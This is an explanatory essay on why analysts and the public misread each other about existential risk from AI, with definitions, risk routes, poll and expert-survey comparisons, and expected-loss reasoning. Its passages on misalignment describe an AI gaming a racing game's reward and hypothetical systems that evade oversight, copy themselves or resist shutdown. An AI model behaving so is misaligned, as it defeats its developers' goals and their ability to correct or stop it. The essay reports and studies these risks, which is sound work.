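# How risk and security analysts and the public misunderstand each other about existential risk from AI

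## What analysts are warning about, and who is listening

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some risk analysts and security specialists treat it like other unlikely disasters, and think it deserves attention now because the loss would be so large. Many people who hear this take it for science fiction. Others take it as a forecast that the end is near, which the speaker may not have meant. The two sides do disagree about AI, but they also misunderstand each other, partly because of the vocabulary.

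### Existential, extinction and catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), defined an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of that life's potential. His four classes are human extinction, a civilisation that stalls permanently, one that matures with flaws nobody can repair, and one that reaches a good position and later ruins it. Extinction risk is narrower and covers only the death of every human. Catastrophic risk, as distinct from both, is the risk of very large harm that humanity survives.

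In one possible AI catastrophe, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) could break into electrical grids, water systems and banks. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* reported a similar warning from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and noted that such attacks could kill people without ending humanity.

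Causing extinction would take far more. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, worked through the numbers in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100 percent lethality. The main obstacle for an AI system would be reaching the communities that isolated themselves once the pandemic began.

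Suppose governments and companies hand one decision after another to AI systems until people have no realistic way to take the decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call this permanent human disempowerment and point out that people could survive it and even prosper. On their account, delegation becomes an existential loss only when the means of reversing it are permanently gone.

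Official and academic writers do not all follow these distinctions. In the U.S. Code, "existential risk" means only the potential for human extinction, so a permanent loss of control to AI that left everyone alive would not qualify. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also counts lasting disempowerment and unrecoverable collapse as existential. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, and gives several million deaths as an example of the broader category. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from a programme with Chinese and British co-leads, groups catastrophic and existential risks together as having consequences that are widespread and "difficult to reverse", a much weaker condition than permanence.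 Two people who agree on every fact can therefore give different probabilities for "existential risk" from AI if one uses the statutory definition and the other uses Bostrom's.

### The main routes

In the easiest route to picture, a group wants a biological weapon and an AI model supplies the expertise it lacks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey of 272 experts, describes two versions, in which non-experts might manage to make existing weapons or experts might get help designing new ones. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that over 100 experts helped guide, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. This does not show that a novice with a chatbot can make one.

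An AI system acting outside human control could cause harm that nobody intended. The usual explanation starts with misalignment, a mismatch between the goal a system pursues and the goal its developers wanted. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives a small example. Developers trained a program to collect points in a racing game, expecting it to win races, but it learned to go round in circles collecting points.

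In a game this does no damage. The concern is a far more capable system that has a wrong goal and access to real infrastructure. Extra resources and continued operation are useful for many different goals, so such a system might evade oversight, copy itself or resist being switched off. Sienicki and Sienicki stress the word "might", because whether a system behaves this way depends on its objective and the constraints around it. They add that the argument does not require the system to be conscious or hostile.

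The International AI Safety Report found that the systems it assessed could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would need to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown, though Axios also pointed to recent cases of AI agents doing harm on their own. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed existing definitions of "loss of control" and found too little agreement for policymakers to work with.

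AI that speeds up its own development is a less familiar idea. Developers use AI systems to do AI research, the improved systems do that research better, and each round takes less time than the one before. I. J. Good described the possibility in 1965. Faster research is not in itself a harm, but it could leave people too little time to notice a problem and correct it. Sienicki and Sienicki write the worry as a gap:

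G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI(t) stands for the consequential things AI systems can do at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the equation is shorthand and can't be used to measure the gap. The gap can widen without causing disaster if the safeguards had margin to spare, and it may already be unsafe even if it stays constant.

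Assessments of how near this is have changed. In July 2025 the Brookings commentary found no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. That judgement is now dated. In September 2026 Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described a year of large gains in autonomy, hacking ability and AI's capacity to accelerate AI research.

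On every route, the speaker has to do more than show that something could go badly wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki, who analyze concepts and don't estimate a probability, break a typical path to extinction into four links: an initial failure, its spread, people's failure to stop it, and survivors' failure to recover. Each link needs its own argument, so a listener who accepts the early links and doubts the later ones is not necessarily confused.

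### The sentence of May 2023

For years, existential risk from AI was a topic mostly for specialists. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments and raising the possibility of losing control of civilisation. The claim about extinction reached a mass audience on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement with a long list of signatures. The *Statement on AI Risk* reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

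The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. According to the preamble, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to show them how many others shared their concern. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Vincent in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". In the forum post *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers said they hoped to bring the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions a person can express without seeming extreme.

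The sentence's brevity made it easy to sign, but it gives no probability, date or route to extinction. Hendrycks listed possible routes, including bioweapons, in an email to CBS that Bova (2023) quoted the next day in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*. Calling the risk "a global priority alongside" nuclear war is a claim about how much attention it deserves, but the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made a claim about its size by putting it "on Scale with Nuclear War". The sentence also applies the word "extinction" only to AI, and Vermeer's team concluded that even the launch of every warhead in existence would probably leave survivors. A reader could take the sentence as a call for research funding or as a prediction of the end of the world. Bruce Schneier, one of the security specialists who signed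 it, later had second thoughts.

Headlines described the signatories differently. The Center used "Top AI Scientists", the German broadcaster DW ran *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the Australian ABC wrote "Tech world", and *Entrepreneur* magazine wrote "Global Tech Leaders". Each description fits some of the signatories, but none shows whether anyone on the list estimates risks for a living.

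### Who is speaking

The "experts" come from several professions that work in different ways. National-security and intelligence analysts study what adversaries could do and by what means. Vermeer is one of these analysts. His team started with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and concluded that extinction through AI would be very hard to bring about, but not impossible.

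Computer-security specialists disagree about whether AI poses an extinction risk. Dawn Song, the most cited scholar in the field, signed the 2023 statement. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, told Gulf News that the extinction arguments are unsound and called them "sci-fi".

Professional risk analysts treat AI as one hazard among many and ask how it compares with the others. In a law of December 2022, the US Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risk within a year and again every ten years. The law's examples include pandemics, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and emerging technologies. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at RAND prepared a report under that law.

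AI safety researchers study how advanced AI could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. Most of the technical argument about loss of control comes from them, and many have no training in risk analysis or security. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) explain that people in their field talk about extinction rather than lesser disasters because it is comparatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters. They also say they are not arguing that extinction is likely. The word helps computer scientists keep their discussion focused, but people outside the field may well hear it as a forecast.

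Company executives are often the loudest voices, but being an executive does not make someone a member of any of these professions. Executives know the technology from the inside and also have a commercial interest in selling it.

### Who is listening

The general public, journalists and politicians have different uses for a warning. Members of the public mostly hear warnings second-hand and have no duty to act on them. Journalists both hear warnings and retell them, and they sometimes object for reasons other than disbelief. In September 2026, public alarm followed a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. At the time, Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that such posts leave people anxious and unsure what to do next. This complaint is about whether the posts are useful, so more evidence for the danger would not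 answer it.

The Brookings commentary described policymakers in 2025 as inclined to dismiss existential concerns as overblown, and described that year's Paris summit as a turn away from those concerns. But Congress had already passed a law that mentions extinction, and Representative Ted Lieu had signed the 2023 statement. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

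The claim that experts worry while the public scoffs is therefore a hypothesis, and both halves need testing. Specialists are divided. The Center's own press release cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans already believed that AI threatens humanity's future, and most respondents in US polls from September 2026 said they were concerned.

### From reasoning to response

Misunderstandings can arise at several steps between an analyst's concern and a listener's reaction. First, the analyst reasons that a small chance of an enormous loss deserves effort. Many people do not reason this way in daily life, and some reject it on principle. The analyst then has to express the conclusion as a scenario or a number. Coxon wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". The number is often p(doom), the informal name for a person's own probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe.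 Axios noted that some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society.

Listeners interpret a warning for themselves, and may hear a guess as a measurement or use a film to fill in a scenario the warning leaves out. They also judge separately whether to trust the speaker. Someone can fully understand the argument and still suspect, as some of the critics in Gulf News do, that AI companies describe worst cases to make their own work look important. Response comes last, and belief alone does not determine it. People who find the warning credible may support a law, change nothing, or only worry, while someone who doubts that AI will kill anyone may want strict rules for other reasons.

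## What surveys show about the beliefs of experts and the public

When pollsters ask, most Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Far fewer rate extinction as a high risk, and hardly any voters rank AI among their most important issues. Experts disagree with one another even more. In one group of skilled forecasters, the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was below half a percent, while a group of AI safety leaders gave a median of 25 percent for a broader outcome. The size of the gap between experts and the public, and sometimes its direction, therefore depends on which experts are surveyed and which question is used.

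### Public concern

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest recent figure for public concern. It found that 73 percent of US adults were very concerned (38 percent) or somewhat concerned (35 percent) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 14 percent were not so concerned, and 11 percent were not concerned at all. The results came out on 30 September, after weeks of public warnings about rogue AI agents.

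Two weeks earlier, on 13–15 September, the London polling firm Public First had asked 2,064 US adults about the size of the risk in an online poll for Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. That adds up to 63 percent, which the newspaper rounded up to "about two-thirds". Without those who chose "moderate", the total is 37 percent.

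ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports the lowest figure of the autumn, with 33 percent of adults seeing a "high risk" of human extinction due to the growth of AI. Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, using a panel whose members it recruits by random sampling. Larger shares saw a high risk of every other danger on the list, including AI hacking secure computer systems (73 percent), many jobs disappearing (65 percent), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62 percent) and growing inequality (54 percent). Losing the ability to make decisions resembles, in milder form, the gradual disempowerment some analysts describe, and nearly twice as many people rated it a high risk as did so for extinction.

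Many concerned people have a human attacker in mind. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 percent said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same order from a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using the models to do harm. The CBS question was about harm in general, so it can't show how many people expect extinction. Neither poll supports reading the 73 percent as agreement with the loss-of-control argument in particular.

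These worries predate September's news. In Yahoo/YouGov (2025), a survey of 1,770 adults on 23–27 October 2025, 53 percent said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 percent that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. These figures are from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay.

Seven months later, a poll by the magazine The Argument produced a figure about half as high. Of the 3,008 registered voters it surveyed between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27 percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Registered voters differ somewhat from adults in general, but probably not by enough to explain a drop of 26 points. The wording may have mattered more, since "go extinct" is narrower than "destroy humanity", which can suggest a ruined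 society.

YouGov has asked one question over a longer period. In April 2023, shortly after the open letter calling for a pause, it asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. By the end of 2024 the combined figure had fallen from 46 to 36 percent, in a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults that MarketingProfs reported. YouGov found that it then rose between March and June 2025. The 2023 figure may be a little high, since the question came last of three and the first two could have made people more worried. Even so, concern has both fallen and risen, so a poll taken in a month of alarming headlines may not reflect opinion a year later.

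Outside the US, the research company Russian Field and the science site Naked Science surveyed 1,800 Russian adults online on 3–6 November 2026. They asked whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. The newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) wrote that over 60 percent considered the fears justified, but the answers it lists add up to 59 percent (18 percent "definitely" and 41 percent "rather"). Another 31 percent thought the fears exaggerated, and 10 percent couldn't say. The share who considered the fears justified is close to the 63 percent of Americans who expected AI to become uncontrollable, although the Russians judged only whether the fears were reasonable, not whether they expected them to come true. Sixty-eight percent of Russian respondents over 60 called the fears justified, compared with 49 percent of those under 30.

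### Why the percentages differ so much

The table lists the US results, which all concern the survival of humanity and range from 27 to 73 percent.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% concerned (19% very) |
| YouGov, in MarketingProfs | 27 Nov–3 Dec 2024 | 1,110 adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 36% concerned |
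| Yahoo/YouGov, in SmarterArticles | 23–27 Oct 2025 | 1,770 adults | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood of extinction because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 Sept 2026 | 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate (37% significant or almost certain) |
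| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 Sept 2026 | US adults | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned (38% very) |
| ABC News | 9–13 Oct 2026 | 2,545 adults | Risk of extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

Much of the spread comes from the word "concerned". A person can be concerned about something because it is likely, or because it would be terrible if it happened. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in two can both honestly answer "somewhat concerned". The 73 percent therefore includes people who would give very different probabilities if a pollster asked for them. It may also include people who reason much as a risk analyst does and worry about an unlikely event because of the harm it would do.

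The answer options in a survey also affect its results. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reports a survey of 1,509 adults, taken between 30 July and 4 August 2025, about AI dominating humans. Of those surveyed, 21 percent were extremely concerned, 20 percent very concerned, 28 percent somewhat concerned and 25 percent not at all concerned, while 5 percent said they were unfamiliar with the topic. There was no option for being slightly or not very concerned, so anyone with mild doubts had to pick "somewhat" or "not at all". A headline could accurately say that 41 percent were very or extremely concerned, or that 69 percent were at least somewhat concerned.

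Naming AI in the question may also raise the share of people who say they are concerned. In 2023, YouGov found that 46 percent were concerned about the possibility that AI would end the human race. When another YouGov survey asked about "a technology" instead, 41 percent were concerned, although anyone concerned about AI should also be concerned about a technology doing this. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, but a named threat may also be easier to picture than an unnamed one. Some respondents have probably never considered the matter before being asked, and the wording can easily sway an opinion formed on the spot.

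The polls differ much less in how many people gave the strongest answers. In the three autumn polls in the table, 38 percent were very concerned, 37 percent saw a significant risk or near certainty, and 33 percent saw a high risk. The questions differ, and nobody has shown that the same kinds of people gave these answers. Still, "about a third of US adults took the danger very seriously" summarizes that autumn's polls better than "three-quarters of Americans fear extinction" or "the public thinks it is science fiction".

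### What experts say

Surveys of experts usually ask for a probability, which removes the ambiguity of "concerned", but the answers still depend on how the question is worded. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5 percent. Others were asked how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause such an outcome, and their median was 10 percent. Losing control is only one way AI could bring about that outcome, so the second probability should have been smaller.

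The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Experts debated their estimates with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. The organisers counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. Individual answers varied far more than these medians. Across domain experts and superforecasters together, the middle 90 percent of answers ran from about one in a million to 37 percent, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. Both this tournament and the AI Impacts survey predate the large gains in AI capability of 2025 and 2026, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

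In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential security asked attendees, who work on the problem full time, to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Half of the answers were between 14 and 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent. Nine people gave 70 percent or more.

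Selection bias pushes this estimate upwards. People rarely spend their careers on existential risk unless they already think it is substantial, the organisers chose whom to invite, and only some attendees let their answers be published. One critic of the survey argued that the guests came from a single cluster of opinion within the field, which accounts for perhaps 30 percent of the thinking on the subject. The estimate may still be right, since the people who have studied a danger most closely may be right about it, but it is the view of a concerned group and doesn't represent experts in general.

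The median of 25 percent also includes outcomes other than death. One respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10 percent and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were no longer around. A newspaper would misreport the group's beliefs if it described the median as "a one in four chance that AI kills everyone."

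Like the public, many of these specialists worry about what people will do with AI. Of the 59, 43 wanted more effort put into preventing humans from using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On takeover by misaligned AI, opinion leaned slightly towards less effort than at present. These answers don't show which danger the specialists think is bigger, since a field can put too much effort into its largest problem, but they do suggest that it is too simple to describe the public as afraid of bad people and experts as afraid of rogue machines.

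The survey of 272 experts mentioned earlier, on the severity of AI risks, had more varied participants, including professors, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and risk practitioners from banks and other large companies. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts give judgements over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. For each of 24 kinds of risk, the participants divided the probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments carried on as usual. Assuming practical, affordable precautions, they still put the chance above 10 percent for five risks and above 5 percent for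 all 24.

"Catastrophic" here included outcomes far less severe than extinction, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage (which a single severe hurricane can cause), or a collapse of democratic norms or privacy. The experts' concern about such outcomes is a good reason for governments to act, but it doesn't show that the experts expect humanity to end. The 10 percent isn't directly comparable to the public's 33 percent for a high risk of extinction, because the two figures refer to different events.

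The Delphi panel is also the only one of these groups that deliberately included people who manage risk for a living. The others consist mainly of AI researchers, AI safety specialists and forecasters. Surveying a representative sample of intelligence analysts, computer-security professionals or insurers about the probability of extinction through AI would show more directly what these professions believe. For now, claims about what "security experts" believe rest mostly on public statements by individuals, who disagree with one another.

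### Comparing experts with the public

Most news stories that compare experts with the public confuse two kinds of percentage. A poll gives the share of people who chose an answer, while an expert survey usually gives the median probability that experts assigned to an event. If 63 percent of Americans see at least a moderate risk and the median AI safety leader gives a probability of 25 percent, it isn't useful to say that one number is higher than the other.

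Experts' probability estimates can be roughly compared with poll answers by working out how many experts would have picked the pollster's answer. If "likely" means a chance of at least 50 percent, then at least a quarter of the 59 summit respondents thought extinction or permanent disempowerment likely. In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters called extinction likely. Pessimism was therefore about as common among voters as among AI safety leaders, even though the leaders were judging a broader and so more probable outcome. AI researchers were much less pessimistic than the public. Half of them gave 5 percent or less on the basic AI Impacts question, which few people would call likely, while 53 percent of Americans in the Yahoo/YouGov survey said that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. These comparisons are crude, because people use the word "likely" in different ways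 and the surveys were years apart, but they suggest that most groups of experts are less pessimistic than the public.

Studies that asked both groups the same questions have found similar results. In 2024 Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked AI experts and registered US voters about 18 risks from AI, from biased systems and misinformation to the collapse of civilisation. The voters considered the risks more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and they wanted slower development. Both groups preferred international oversight to leaving the matter to national governments or companies. This study is better evidence of which group rates the risks higher than any comparison between separate polls, because everyone rated the same list on the same scales.

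In April 2025 Pew published a larger comparison. It found that 56 percent of AI experts and 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. About half of the public felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15 percent of the experts. These questions were about AI's effects in general and don't measure belief in extinction. A researcher who expects AI to do a great deal of good may still see a 5 percent chance of disaster, and people can dislike AI for reasons unrelated to survival. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that experts are alarmed and the public is complacent.

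Knowledge doesn't clearly explain differences in concern about AI, because the evidence is mixed on whether people grow calmer or more alarmed as they learn about it. In the 2024 YouGov survey, 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 36 percent of adults overall. But a survey described below found that frequent users of AI tend to worry less about its effect on politics. When YouGov asked about technology in general, 43 percent of people who had worked in the tech industry were concerned, about the same as the 41 percent of everyone else. More of the tech workers said they were not concerned (51 against 45 percent), because fewer of them were undecided. These surveys measure different kinds of experience (knowing about AI, using it and working in technology), and none can separate the effect of experience from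 the kind of person who seeks it out.

### Belief and priority

The public differs most from alarmed analysts when people have to rank their concerns. In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters thought extinction through AI likely, but only 6 percent of all voters listed AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25 percent of all voters, did not list AI.

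The poll's headline overstates the result by claiming that these voters "don't care". Someone who ranks AI third, behind the cost of living and health care, may care a good deal about it. Others may think that voting can't change the outcome, or may have answered a question about extinction without much thought and then returned to their everyday problems. Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. The poll is consistent with that explanation but can't confirm it, because it didn't record why people ranked the issues as they did.

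People also rank AI below several other possible causes of human extinction. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 adult citizens picked up to three likely causes from a list in August 2025. Nuclear war came first with 55 percent, followed by climate change with 34, a pandemic with 26, an asteroid with 22, and robots or AI with 16. The ranking is of likelihood and doesn't show how much people think about any of the causes. Although AI ranked low, a majority in the Yahoo/YouGov survey two months later called the destruction of humanity by AI at least somewhat likely. Both results can be true, since a person may think several disasters likely and AI only the fourth likeliest.

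Limiting respondents to three choices from a list also makes it hard to compare political parties. Republicans picked AI more often than Democrats, by 18 to 12 percent, but in the ABC News poll of October 2026, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Opinion may have shifted in the 14 months between the two surveys, during which President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax. But the limit also left Democrats less room to pick AI, because 56 percent of them had used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans. Finding out which party worries more about extinction from AI requires a question that doesn't make respondents choose between AI and other dangers.

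When people rate many fears separately, AI ranks near the top, but for more immediate reasons than existential risk. In the 2026 edition of an annual survey of Americans' fears by Chapman University in California, AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Corrupt government officials came first, as they do every year. Fears about AI replacing people at work and damaging personal relationships also made the top 25.

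Chapman's researchers surveyed 1,221 adults on 7–21 April 2026, before the summer's incidents with AI agents. According to a Greek news report, Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, 51.9 percent were afraid or very afraid of AI's effect on politics and 49.7 percent of its effect on the economy, compared with 61.1 percent for corrupt officials. Among people who used AI at least once a week, 46 percent feared its effect on politics, compared with 55 percent of those who never used it. Gazzetta also notes that this was the first edition with questions specifically about worries over AI. AI's first appearance in the top ten is therefore not evidence that the fear has grown.

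Other data do show growing unease about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which surveyed people on 22–28 June, found that concern was still rising among young adults and that worry about job losses was growing. In the ABC poll, about twice as many people saw a high risk of job losses as saw a high risk of extinction.

Although the public ranks AI as a low priority, many people follow news about it and have opinions on policy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 69 percent said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Slowing down would be good, according to 55 percent, while 13 percent thought it would be bad. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent supported making AI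 companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. People with these views may never write to a politician about them, and a candidate who reads only the issue rankings could easily miss how popular such rules are.

The rankings could also change quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion in the US. Overturning Roe v. Wade, the court ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. His own poll shows a small sign of the same pattern in AI. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two where AI has already had the most effect.

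## How a small chance of an enormous loss is weighed

An analyst can think that AI will probably not cause human extinction and still want governments to act on the possibility. The analyst multiplies the probability of a harm by its size, so a very large harm can matter even when it is unlikely. People do something similar when they buy smoke alarms or wear seat belts. Many critics accept this reasoning for house fires but doubt that it works for extinction, where nobody knows the probability and the size of the loss can outweigh every other consideration.

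### Expected loss

The expected loss from a risk is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In an invented example, disaster A has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people, and disaster B has a 50 percent chance of killing 10 million.

A: 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 lives

B: 0.5 × 10,000,000 = 5,000,000 lives

A is 50 times less likely than B, but its expected loss is 16 times as large. B would have the larger expected loss only if the probability of A fell below 1 in 1,600.

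The word "expected" can mislead, because A will kill either everyone or no one, and nobody expects it to kill 80 million. That figure is an average over many imagined repetitions. Extinction can happen only once, so some people doubt that an average is the right guide. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, reply that the usual alternative is to be more cautious than the average would suggest, which gives a small chance of disaster more weight. This doesn't answer people who think that very small probabilities should be ignored.

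A larger expected loss also doesn't determine where money should go. Suppose a government can afford either to halve the chance of B or to cut the chance of A from 1 percent to 0.99 percent. Halving the chance of B saves 2.5 million lives on average, while reducing the chance of A saves 800,000. Someone can agree that extinction is the bigger risk and still spend the money on B, because the money can do more to reduce that risk.

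Some AI researchers and campaigners have adopted this reasoning as a principle. *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017) discusses a proposed rule that efforts to reduce catastrophic and existential risks from AI should be "commensurate with their expected impact". Under that rule, a low probability of disaster isn't enough to justify doing nothing.

### The threshold for ignoring a risk

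The same arithmetic shows how unlikely a disaster must be before people can reasonably ignore it. Let p be the probability of the disaster, L the loss if it happens, and C the cost of a precaution that would prevent it, in the same units as L. The precaution is worth its cost when the expected loss is greater than that cost:

p × L > C

Dividing both sides by L gives the threshold:

p > C / L

Under this rule, people may ignore a risk only if its probability is below the cost of the precaution divided by the loss the precaution would avert. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a precaution costs $80 billion and that a society will pay $1 million to prevent one death. The threshold is then 1 in 125 if 10 million lives are at stake, and 1 in 100,000 if 8 billion are. Few precautions work perfectly, and if this one removed only a tenth of the risk, the threshold would be ten times as high,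 or 1 in 10,000 with 8 billion lives at stake.

How likely a danger must be to justify a precaution depends on what the precaution requires. Studying a danger takes few resources, so even a remote chance can justify it. Halting a whole technology means giving up a great deal, so it requires a much higher probability. A person can therefore consistently believe that extinction from AI is likely enough to justify research but not a ban.

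The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks people overlook this principle partly because it has no familiar slogan like "correlation is not causation", and he wanted to give it one.

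Price's main example is a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. A week later, a *Washington Post* article called existential risk from AI "a purely hypothetical risk". In Price's view, both dismissed the danger without considering how sure they needed to be. The editorial also raised the concern that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Price answers that regulators can deal with both, and that decisions made now may limit the choices available later. This is a fair answer about regulation, but time and money are limited, and a low threshold for taking a risk seriously doesn't settle how much of a budget it should get.

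Price also concludes that people who want to set the risk aside bear the burden of showing that it is extremely improbable, and that people who raise it have much less to prove. A criminal court puts the burden on the prosecution because it treats convicting an innocent person as the worse mistake. An emergency room admits many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one could be fatal. Price thinks extinction resembles the hospital case.

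Price recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. For AI, Price suggests a crude upper limit on acceptable risk of 1 in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. The comparison conveys the scale he has in mind, but it is hard to apply because airlines run about 100,000 flights a day and nothing in AI development clearly corresponds to one flight.

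### Why very small estimates are hard to trust

Someone could accept Price's principle and answer that the probability really is tiny. Ord and colleagues explain why such an answer needs more support than it usually gets. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The argument may contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake is often far greater than one in a billion. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

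P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The term P(X|A) is the report's own estimate, and P(X|not A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it were:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

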